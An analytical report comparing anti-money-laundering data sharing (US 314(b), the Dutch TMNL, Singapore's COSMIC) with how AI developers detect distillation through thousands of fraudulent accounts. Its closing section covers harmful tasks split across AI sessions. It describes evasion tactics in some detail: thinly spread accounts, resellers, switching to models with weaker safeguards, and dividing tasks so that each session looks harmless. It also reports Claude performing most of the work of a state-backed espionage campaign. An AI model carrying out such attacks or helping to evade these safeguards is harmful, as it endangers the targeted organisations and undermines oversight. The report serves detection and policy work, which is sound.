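Suppose Lena is an innocent florist. Bank C receives A's request about Daniel, decides Lena's account isn't worth the trouble and closes it. C tells other banks about the closure, as the 2026 fact sheet allows. When Lena applies to bank D, D has a warning from A about the payment and another from C about the account. Both come from A's doubts about Daniel, since C had no evidence of its own, but they look like two reasons to refuse her.

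Lena may never learn why she lost her account. The regulation doesn't require anyone to tell her, and it has no procedure for correcting mistakes. Stipano points out that customers can sue over a wrongful disclosure, but Lena would first have to find out about it. The draft Indian rules on suspected mules would give her a reason and a chance to explain.

Sharing raw alerts would make such mistakes more common. If the bank with a million accounts in the earlier example passed on every alert before an analyst reviewed it, nearly four in five of the people it named would have done nothing wrong. The bank might still qualify for the safe harbour, because a one-in-five chance of laundering could well be a reasonable basis for suspicion.

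Sharing reduces customers' privacy even when nobody loses an account. The 2025 participants included about 320 casinos and card clubs, and a bank may send any of them a customer's personal details if it has a proper purpose. Sidley and McDermott both warn that other federal and state privacy laws still matter, but those laws do little for a customer who doesn't know about the exchange.

Supporters can reply that banks already close accounts on thin evidence, and that asking another bank can clear a customer as easily as condemn her. The second point holds if the bank asks before it decides. The advisory firm Compliance Alliance, in *Heard it Through the FI Portal*, tells banks to share only relevant information and not to treat the system as "a rumor mill with a safe harbor".

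Telling every customer about every request would protect people like Lena, but it would also warn people like Daniel. A more limited rule could require a bank to find some evidence in its own records before closing an account because of another bank's warning, and to name the source of any warning it passes on. Bank D would then know that it had one doubtful report about Lena instead of two.

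## Shared monitoring in the Netherlands and Singapore

American banks can share information under Section 314(b) only if they already suspect something, and a well-split scheme may not raise suspicion at any of them. Five Dutch banks tried to solve this by pooling data on their business customers' payments in a joint organisation, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), which searched for patterns before anyone suspected anything. They began winding it down four years after founding it. Singapore's central bank chose a narrower system, COSMIC, in which banks share information about a customer only after specified warning signs appear.

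### How payments went in and alerts came out

In September 2019, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank announced a six-month study of whether they could technically and legally monitor transactions together, according to ABN AMRO's *Dutch banks join forces to fight money-laundering* (2019). They founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020. The five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*.

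According to *Wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*, a brochure from the Dutch Banking Association (NVB), account numbers, company names and other identifying details were replaced with codes that meant nothing to TMNL before it received the payment data. TMNL then searched the pooled payments for warning signs, such as large cash deposits and frequent transfers to risky countries, and for networks that crossed from one bank to another. When it found something, it alerted each bank involved, but only about that bank's own customers. The bank, which knew which customer the code stood for, investigated alone and decided for itself whether to report to FIU-Nederland, the country's financial intelligence unit. *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (Couvée, 2020) described these arrangements as the banks were setting them up.

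In the scatter-gather example, A pays B, C and D, who all pay E. If these were five Dutch companies at five different banks, TMNL would have had all six payments. It would have sent out five alerts, and the one to Rabobank might have concerned only B, whose account shows one payment in and one payment out. An analyst at Rabobank could reasonably find nothing wrong with B and close the case, and so could the analysts at the other four banks. Detecting the scheme therefore depended heavily on how fully each alert described the rest of the pattern.

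The banks also planned not to tell TMNL how their investigations ended, because of EU privacy law and the risk of tipping off suspects, so TMNL would not have learned which of its alerts were right. This looks like a serious handicap, because in Project Hertha a payment system without labelled examples of past laundering found only a small fraction of the illicit accounts. The banks could partly make up for this, since their compliance staff were allowed to discuss new laundering methods and share the names of companies suspected of taking part in a larger scheme.

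### Cocaine and fruit importers

In the pilot, the banks pooled one year of transactions. Jeroen Rijpkema, the programme manager, told Couvée that the analysis had uncovered previously unknown criminal schemes, including conspiracies to smuggle cocaine through companies that import fruit and vegetables from Latin America.

The banks had hoped for discoveries like this. But the project's own manager picked the example, and he didn't say how many honest fruit importers the same analysis had flagged. Siegers, who was TMNL's chief executive, also presents the collaboration as a success in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*.

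The NVB's brochure gives many figures for the banks' separate monitoring but none for TMNL's alerts. Dutch banks spent €1.4 billion a year on their anti-laundering duties and assigned 13,000 employees to them, one in five of their staff. About 95% of their alerts were false alarms. In 2021 they reported about 263,000 unusual transactions to FIU-Nederland, which declared about 47,000 of them (18%) suspicious. The NVB concludes that banks had reported more than 200,000 transactions unnecessarily, and expects joint monitoring to make the reports more relevant.

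That conclusion goes too far. Dutch banks must report transactions that are merely unusual, including any that meet fixed criteria such as a certain amount, and FIU-Nederland then decides which are suspicious. The finance minister defended this arrangement in Van der Lee and Van Weyenberg's *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee* (2024), a set of written answers to a member of parliament, partly on the grounds that the unit has police information that banks lack. Many of the 200,000 reports were therefore ones the system was designed to produce.

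The brochure also describes a market trader with accounts at two banks. He normally deposits his cash at the first, which knows his business and finds the deposits unremarkable. When the deposit machine there is out of order, he uses the second bank instead. That bank has only seen his card payments, so it raises an alert and starts asking questions. If both banks' records were combined, the deposit would look ordinary.

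It would, but the second bank would still have questioned him. The banks ran TMNL alongside their own monitoring, so the second bank's alert would have gone off whatever TMNL concluded. To spare the trader, the bank would have had to let TMNL's wider view override its own system, and Dutch law did not let banks outsource their monitoring.

### The case against watching everyone

In October 2022 the Dutch government sent parliament a bill that would have allowed some outsourcing and given joint monitoring a firmer legal basis. It would also have extended the monitoring to private customers, except for payments under €100 between private individuals. Much of the argument over TMNL was about this bill. The strongest criticism came from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, and concerned the plan to include private customers, not TMNL's existing work on businesses.

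The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had objected to an earlier draft of the bill. Its *Advies consultatieversie voorstel voor de wet plan van aanpak witwassen* (2020) advised the government not to proceed unless it resolved those objections. The government made changes, including the €100 limit and the use of pseudonyms, but the authority called the revised system "a banking dragnet", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022).

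Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen* (2023), a letter to the finance minister, sets out the reasoning. Under EU law, a measure that limits the protection of personal data must suit its purpose, be the least intrusive option available, and do no harm out of proportion to its benefit. The bill covered about 10 billion transactions a year by 35 million customers of banks with 90% of the market, and almost none of those customers were under suspicion. (The Netherlands has about 18 million people, so the 35 million must count many of them more than once.) If 47,000 of the 10 billion transactions are suspicious, the share is about one in 213,000. The true share is higher because banks miss a lot of laundering, but even a share a hundred times higher would be only about one in 2,000.

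Payments can also reveal a person's religion, politics and health, and the authority warned that profiling people by their payments could lead to discrimination. It worried too that a government with a complete record of payments for one purpose might use it for others, such as collecting tax.

The banks replied that they already had to monitor every payment, from one cent upwards. TMNL could not identify the customers, and no bank could see another's transactions. The banks added that their questions about innocent payments are also an intrusion, and that better detection would make them rarer.

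Their first point is a good one, since every payment the bill would have exposed was already being watched. But pooling also connects payments made through different banks. Someone who receives her salary at one bank and pays her therapist from another has some privacy because neither bank sees both payments. The same pooling that connects A, B and E would also connect her salary and her therapist. This matters less for companies, so TMNL's restriction to business payments is easier to defend than the bill.

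The authority accepted that pseudonyms greatly reduce the danger if data leak, but pointed out that the data are still analysed and customers still face the consequences. The customer's bank matches the pseudonym to a name as soon as it receives an alert.

According to the NVB, the €100 limit would have removed 60 to 70% of the transaction data, but the authority thought the rest was still far too much. One member of parliament proposed a limit of €3,000. The banks opposed raising the limit because small payments can complete a pattern, and the history of smurfing supports the banks. Moving €90,000 between private individuals while keeping the payments out of the pool would have taken at least 901 payments under the €100 limit, but only 31 under the €3,000 limit.

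The authority also doubted that a national system could do much about an international crime, because launderers could send the money across the border, where the pool would not cover it. This is a fair reason not to expect too much, but the cocaine importers ran an international scheme and still left a trail in Dutch payments.

### Refused by every bank

When a bank drops a suspected launderer, he may just move to a competitor. The NVB complained that criminals learn from every refusal and use what they learn in their next application, while the next bank doesn't know what the first one found. The bill would have required a bank to ask a higher-risk customer's previous banks what risks they had found, and required those banks to answer.

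If TD's competitors had been under such a duty, they would have had to tell TD why they had dropped the customers it was taking on. But the duty would have been just as effective against people whom a bank had misjudged. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, feared that some customers, "rightly or not", would find no bank willing to take them, because one bank's refusal would strongly influence the next bank's decision. The Dutch right to a basic bank account offered little protection, since banks can refuse one on anti-laundering grounds and the right doesn't cover the accounts of self-employed people. In its evidence to parliament in January 2023, the authority said the bill gave customers who were refused no remedy except a slow and expensive court case.

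The danger came mainly from this duty to ask and answer. TMNL alerted only banks that already had the customer, so a company with one account could lose only that account. If a company had accounts at three of the five banks, all three might receive an alert about the same pattern. Each bank would decide for itself, but the company could still lose all three accounts because of one mistake.

### What Article 75 allows

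The Dutch parliament shelved the bill in September 2023 to leave the decision to the next government. Meanwhile, the EU was negotiating an anti-laundering regulation that would apply directly in every member state. National governments had agreed to let each country decide whether to permit such data sharing. The European Parliament wanted a single rule, and the Commission feared that financial firms would move to the most permissive country. According to the minister's answers to Van der Lee, the Netherlands alone insisted on a national option and failed to get it.

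The result, Article 75 of the regulation, allows information-sharing partnerships. The finance ministry explained how the article differs from the Dutch bill in *Bijlage 2*, an annex to an April 2024 letter.

| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may share | Banks | All firms with anti-laundering duties; public bodies may join |
| About whom | All customers, except for private payments under €100 | Higher-risk customers, and those about whom a firm needs more information to judge the risk |
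| What | Transactions | Also customer details, ownership and suspicious transactions |
| Check beforehand | None | Firms must notify their supervisor, which verifies the safeguards |
| Review | Within five years | After eight years |

The supervisor must check, where appropriate with the data protection authority, that the partnership has assessed the effect on people's privacy. Members must use pseudonyms and keep logs, and they need permission from the financial intelligence unit before they share a suspicious transaction. They cannot leave the analysis to AI without human involvement. A bank that acts on shared information must make its own assessment and cannot rely on that information alone. Governments may add safeguards, but not so many that partnerships become impossible (Ministerie van Financiën, *Aangepaste stukken TK samenloop AML-pakket en wetsvoorstel PvA witwassen*, 2024).

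The regulation entered into force in July 2024, according to Mondaq's *New EU Anti-Money Laundering Legislation Impacts the Dutch AML Landscape*. Most of the EU package applies from 10 July 2027, according to *Gespreksnotitie voor overleg met Wwft toezichthouders* (2024), an official note for Dutch supervisors.

The second row of the table was the problem for TMNL, which pooled business payments to discover which customers were risky. The regulation lets banks share a customer's data only if they already consider the customer risky or have a reason to find out whether they are. If A, B, C, D and E all look ordinary to their own banks, none of the six payments goes into the pool.

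A partnership could still find the pattern in steps. If ING rated A as high-risk and shared A's three payments, Rabobank, ABN AMRO and Triodos could argue that they need more information about B, C and D, and then share those companies' payments to E. If supervisors interpret "need more information" broadly, a partnership could follow money through several banks, but it would still need a first suspicion, as American banks do.

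### Why TMNL stopped early

In an April 2024 letter, the Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament that none of the bill's provisions could remain unchanged once the EU rules applied (Ministerie van Financiën, *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering*, 2024). The minister proposed keeping only a limit on cash payments. The government later deleted the other three measures, including joint monitoring (Dutch government, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*).

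The minister had also said that TMNL could continue if it met all the EU requirements. In July the banks decided that its current model could not meet them, and began winding down operations while they looked for a model that could, according to *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024). The Paypers, a payments news site, gave the news a milder headline, *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (Musat, 2024). The decision came as a surprise. Only eight months earlier, AML Intelligence (2023) had reported that other countries, particularly Britain, were studying the model.

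The banks stopped three years before the new rules would have forced them to. One likely reason is financial, since TMNL had needed an investment of tens of millions of euros and the new rules would end its model. Another is that its position under existing Dutch law was uncertain. Critics argued that TMNL was already breaking the ban on outsourcing. The minister declined to say whether its work counted as outsourcing, on the grounds that the government doesn't interpret the law in individual cases (*Bijlage 5* (2024)). With joint monitoring no longer in the bill, the banks could not expect parliament to settle the question in their favour.

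The new EU package lets more parties share more kinds of information than current law does, but it gives banks less scope than they had in TMNL to look for schemes that nobody suspects. The consultancy Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) lists TMNL among initiatives that failed and says the package gives banks more room to work together. The Dutch government's *Beleidsreactie 'Vijfpuntenplan VNO-NCW en MKB-Nederland'* likewise says the package allows more sharing than current law.

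The data protection authority still has concerns about the law implementing the package. According to Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet*, the authority considers the law acceptable only if the measures are demonstrably effective and protect privacy well enough. TMNL would have had a stronger case for its effectiveness if it had published how many of its alerts led to a launderer.

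### COSMIC

Singapore took the opposite approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, announced the COSMIC platform on 1 April 2024, the day the law behind it took effect (*MAS Launches COSMIC Platform to Strengthen the Financial System's Defence*, 2024). MAS runs COSMIC and developed it with six banks: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered.

Singapore's platform covers three risks in commercial banking, according to The Asian Banker's *MAS launches digital platform to fight money laundering and terrorism financing*. The first is the misuse of companies and other legal persons, such as shell companies. The second is the misuse of trade finance, for example with false invoices for goods that nobody ships. The third is proliferation financing, or moving money to pay for weapons of mass destruction. The platform therefore doesn't cover a student who lends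 her account to a stranger.

A bank can send three kinds of message, some of which require stronger warning signs than others. Suppose a trading company opens an account at DBS. Within a month it receives S$2 million and sends S$1.9 million to a company at UOB, with no shipping papers to explain the payment.

| Message | When DBS would send it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The warning signs cross a set threshold | Asks UOB about its customer and the payment |
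| Provide | Several signs cross a higher threshold | Tells UOB about the company without waiting for a question |
| Alert | The signs are serious and DBS is dropping the company or turning it away | Puts the company on a watchlist for the other banks |

MAS sets the warning signs and thresholds in a private directive to the banks, according to The Paypers' *MAS to launch an information sharing platform for banks in Singapore*. A leak would help launderers, as it would with a single bank's thresholds, but here staff at six banks must keep the same information secret.

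The alert addresses the problem the NVB called shopping. If the company applies to HSBC next, HSBC will know that DBS has dropped it. The alert also raises the same fear of exclusion as the Dutch bill, so Singapore bars banks from closing an account solely because of information from COSMIC. A bank must make its own assessment and give the customer a chance to explain. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* describes safeguards for legitimate customers as part of the law itself.

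Under such a rule, the florist Lena would probably have kept her account at bank C, which had no evidence of its own against her. But the rule gives customers limited protection, because they don't know what suspicion they are answering. An MAS spokesperson told the Straits Times that it was not advisable to inform people on the list, since criminals among them would cover their tracks (The Straits Times' *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*). She also said that legitimate transactions should not trigger sharing, but some will, because any detector makes mistakes. A company whose shipping papers are merely late can clear itself if its bank asks about them, but not if the bank asks only general questions about its business.

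Sharing was voluntary in the first phase, which was due to last about two years, until around April 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Launches COSMIC Platform for FIs to Share Information on Customers* (2024). MAS planned to make sharing compulsory later, particularly for high-risk cases. Compulsory sharing would deal with the weakness of the American scheme, in which a bank can register and never answer a request.

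### A hundred thousand companies

The two designs can be compared on an invented group of 100,000 business customers, 300 of whom launder money. Of these launderers, 200 show enough warning signs at their own bank to cross a threshold. The other 100 have split their payments well enough to look normal at every bank. 1% of the innocent companies, or 997, also cross the threshold.

| | Pooling, as at TMNL | Sharing on warning signs, as on COSMIC |
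|---|---|---|
| What triggers sharing | Nothing; all payments go in | A bank whose customer crosses a threshold |
| Innocent companies whose data move | 99,700 | 997 |
| In what form | Codes | Names |
| Launderers within reach at the start | 300 | 200 |

Pooling moves data on 99,700 innocent companies, a hundred times as many as the 997 on COSMIC. Being on COSMIC is much worse for any one company, however, because its name is passed to a competing bank with a suspicion attached, while most companies in the pool are codes that no person ever looks at. The Dutch authority objects mostly to pooling's effect on society as a whole, which COSMIC largely avoids. Far fewer people risk wrongful exclusion under COSMIC, but the risk to them is more direct.

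TMNL would have had the data to find the 100 careful launderers, but Hertha suggests that even a well-trained detector with a wide view of transactions misses about half of the illicit accounts. COSMIC would find some of the 100 through their dealings with the other 200. If DBS asks UOB about a suspicious payment, for example, UOB may find that its customer, who had looked normal until then, has received nine more like it. COSMIC can't find a group in which every member looks normal, such as ten couriers who each deposit $9,000.

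The choice also depends on the crime. A bank can notice when one of its own customers is a shell company moving millions with no shipping papers, so COSMIC suits the three risks it covers. Scams that pass through many small personal accounts often leave each bank with very little to notice, so Singapore is testing a pool more like TMNL's for these scams in a trial with five banks.

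## Distillation of Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts

AI companies also have customers who spread their activity over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. A bank usually has records of only part of a smurfing scheme, but Claude had answered all of these requests, so Anthropic's difficulty was working out which accounts belonged together.

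### What distillation copies

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer might send 100,000 programming problems to a strong model, save the answers and train a weaker model to give similar ones. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skill, and its developer avoids much of the cost of research and computing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, describes distillation as a legitimate and widely used method. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

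AI developers object when a competitor distills their models without permission, partly because the competitor benefits from their spending. There is also a safety argument. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its developer releases it openly. In September, Anthropic (2026) added that in its own research a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied answers contained little about either subject.

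Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the companies were also getting around a ban on access. Anthropic has an interest in how people see the campaigns, because it has long supported limits on exporting advanced chips to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for those limits.

### About 670 requests per account

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges (a request and its answer) to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total.

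The 24,000 accounts had sixteen million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted. If they took a month, the average account sent about 22 requests a day. A programmer using an AI agent could exceed that in a morning, because the agent may send a new request at every step.

A daily limit on each account would therefore have achieved little. With a limit of 100 requests, 24,000 accounts could send 2.4 million a day and finish in a week. A limit of ten would extend the work to 67 days, but it would make Claude almost useless to paying customers.

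Later campaigns varied widely in how thinly they spread their requests across accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run the largest campaign yet, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives its dates as 22 April to 5 June. The other rows of the table come from Anthropic's September report, and the last column is simple division.

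| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Zhipu | about 770,000 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |

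A limit of 100 a day would have stopped Zhipu and Alibaba's busiest day, at least until they opened more accounts, but it would have missed the other three.

The Moonshot campaign is the hardest to recognise. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests looked ordinary because they came from ordinary people. Cuckoo smurfing is likewise hard to spot because the account holders are ordinary customers.

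### What joined the accounts

Anthropic named several signals that connected the accounts, and most of them have a counterpart in banking.

| Signal | In the distillation campaigns | In banking |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment methods | DeepSeek's accounts had payment methods in common | The Colombian network at TD reused passports and addresses |
| Synchronised timing | Accounts sent their traffic in step | Mules receive and pass on money within the same few hours |
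| Request metadata | Internet addresses and other technical details matched | Banks check whether one device operates several accounts |
| Repeated prompts | Many accounts sent variations of one request | Many customers deposit sums just below $10,000 |
| Reports from other companies | Other companies had seen the same actors | Banks answer each other's questions under Section 314(b) |

Repeated prompts alone are weak evidence. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is harmless. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Even then, thousands of unrelated people who use the same programming tool may send Claude that tool's built-in instructions word for word, just as many employees may pay the same landlord. A payment card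 shared by hundreds of supposedly separate customers is harder to explain innocently.

Shared cards and timing can link accounts to each other without identifying the principal. To identify the principals, Anthropic relied more on metadata. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans.

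Resellers make this step harder. The Chinese companies mostly reached Claude through proxy services, often called transfer stations, that buy access abroad and resell it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Grouping its accounts by payment card would lead to the reseller, whose customers would include students as well as AI companies. According to the September report, some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic can stop the reseller knowing only that the accounts are connected, but to accuse Alibaba it also has to separate Alibaba's requests from everyone else's.

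### Banned accounts come back

When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller replaces it, much as a launderer replaces a mule. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators first used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved to a second pool after Anthropic banned the first. David, by contrast, needed a few weeks and an assistant manager's help to replace his closed accounts at TD.

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time. In February it tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. In April it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which ChinaTalk says no other major consumer AI platform had done.

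An identity check stops someone who has only an invented name. Uren reports that intermediaries have responded by travelling to low-income countries and recruiting real people to complete the check. These recruits are in the same position as the owners of nominee accounts at a bank. Finding a person for each account costs more than making up a name, so the check should make large pools of accounts more expensive. However, ChinaTalk found that Chinese buyers could usually get access for about a tenth of the official price. Resellers also save money by dividing one subscription among several customers and by passing off weaker models as Claude, so the low price doesn't prove that verified accounts are cheap.

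Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them to AI developers. According to the September report, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought such transcripts from data vendors. The buyer needed no Claude account, so even if Anthropic had correctly identified every account behind those exchanges, it would have found only the people who had asked the questions.

The checks affect many people who are not distilling Claude. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes frequent complaints on Chinese social media that Anthropic has suspended accounts without warning. These users were breaking the rules on where Anthropic offers Claude, so they are not as innocent as a florist whose bank account is closed. But many are students, programmers and hobbyists who use the same resellers as companies that copy Claude on an industrial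 scale.

### Sharing between competitors

Anthropic could detect a campaign against Claude mostly from its own records. A company that divides its requests among Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini is more like the launderer with five banks. According to a September advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the Chinese companies spread their work over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. The agencies urged model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records.

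Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The forum's members had signed a general information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models, threats such as suspected attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

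A warning can matter because distillers move to easier targets. Anthropic says that Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is more direct evidence of displacement than the impressions of TD's executives, though it comes only from Anthropic.

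The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That is far fewer than the thousands of institutions that take part in Section 314(b), but a handful of companies can cover much more of the market in AI than in banking. Three of the six also run large cloud platforms that distillers might use. But the Forum doesn't include the resellers or xAI, the developer of Grok, which the advisory lists among the models that Chinese companies copied. Sharing is also voluntary, as it is for American banks.

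The law protects banks better when they share information, since AI companies have no safe harbour written for distillation. AI companies are also competitors, so exchanging information about customers could raise antitrust questions. According to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that sharing information for cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, unless the information could reveal business details or affect prices.

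How much this matters depends on what the companies share. A stolen card number or an internet address reveals nothing about prices and may be enough for another company to find the same reseller. A record of how much a suspected distiller bought, and at what discount, is commercially sensitive. Agreeing to refuse a reseller together would probably also be riskier than exchanging facts and letting each company decide alone. The companies could therefore share a lot within the 2014 statement, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it, as cautious compliance officers advised against sharing information about fraud before FinCEN's new guidance.

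Meserole, who runs the Forum, asked in June for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. FDD proposed that the two agencies issue a new statement and that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 be amended to cover AI companies explicitly. In 2025 the Trump administration planned a government-led sharing centre, but an official said in February 2026 that it had no timeline.

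Congress was still discussing remedies in November. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party makes recommendations on sharing threat information. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation.

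### What the accused companies and their defenders say

The accused companies have said little. The day after Anthropic's February announcement, none of the three had issued an official statement, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, called distillation a widely adopted technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI.

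In July, US officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), says that the accusations lack evidence and a legal basis, and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It gives no evidence for the claim about American companies.

Other critics doubt that copying a model's answers is theft. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. Anthropic also faces a charge of double standards. Fortune (2026) noted that it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books in bulk from shadow libraries to train its models.

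These are good reasons to hesitate over the word "theft", but they don't excuse the accounts. Opening an account with a false name and a stolen card is fraud, whatever the legal status of Claude's answers. A reseller's customer who pays with his own money and only hides his location has done something less serious, and Anthropic's totals don't separate the two kinds of case.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, objected more specifically that Moonshot would have had to train a new model in 15 days, because Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out on 15 July. This is a strong argument against the idea that K3 was mostly a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers, because developers can add such data late in training. Moonshot may also have had more than 15 days. Uren reports that customers would have their access to Fable restored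 because US export controls ended on 30 June, which suggests that some had used it before. However, Anthropic's September report says that the requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to its Opus models.

Outsiders cannot easily check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had and expressed high confidence, but it didn't publish the metadata. The US agencies' advisory offers some support, since it covers other companies' models and names StepFun, which Anthropic had not. But the advisory says that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies meant work on later versions.

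I put more weight on the finding that large groups of accounts acted together than on any one company's share of the total.

### Copied answers cannot be frozen

A launderer gains little from his deposits until he can bring the money back together and use it, so a slow bank may still freeze some of it. A distiller can use each answer as soon as it arrives. Banning the account a week later stops further copying but recovers nothing, and no court can order the training undone. Distillation also harms the company that runs the accounts by copying a skill from it, whereas laundering hides the proceeds of an earlier crime. That company has a strong reason to look for the culprits, unlike a mule's bank, which often loses nothing.

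Anthropic can also read the requests that accounts send to Claude. A request may reveal its purpose, whereas a bank learns little about a deposit's purpose from its size. Anthropic can therefore look for attempts to copy Claude's reasoning even when they come from a single account, although this also means analysing the requests of customers who have done nothing wrong. Detectors that link separate sessions also rely on the content of requests.

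Providers can also make the copied material less useful, whereas a bank cannot make a criminal's dollars worth less. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and the US agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. An innocent customer who is wrongly suspected could then get worse answers without knowing why.

Some evidence suggests the defences are working. Z.ai missed its planned November release of a new flagship model partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Anthropic's September figures for five companies add up to about 190 million recorded exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase.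 Nine days before the report on Z.ai, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described the use of distillation in China as broadening.

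## Detecting a task divided among many AI sessions and agents

Distillers use many accounts because they want millions of answers. People with other harmful aims may also use many sessions or agents, because each part of a harmful task can look harmless to a safeguard that checks only one session. These parts are harder to add up than deposits. Ten deposits of $9,000 make $90,000, but the parts of a task all differ, so the designer of a detector must first decide what to count.

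### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The campaign was discovered in September 2025. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators' software tracked the whole operation.

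The campaign's pace helped expose it. At its busiest it made several requests per second, and Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Slower operators might have gone unnoticed for longer, just as a daily deposit limit does little to hinder a patient launderer.

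Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, criminals stole keys that give software access to AI models and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Investigators who added up activity by account would have found the key's owner, much as they find an innocent account holder in cuckoo smurfing.

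### Adding up capabilities

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose counting capabilities. Experts first list the components each dangerous project requires. A language model then reads the AI's output from each session and marks which of those components it contains. The detector, also called Magnet, combines the marks from all of a user's sessions and flags the user once the marked components make up a set share of those required for any one project.

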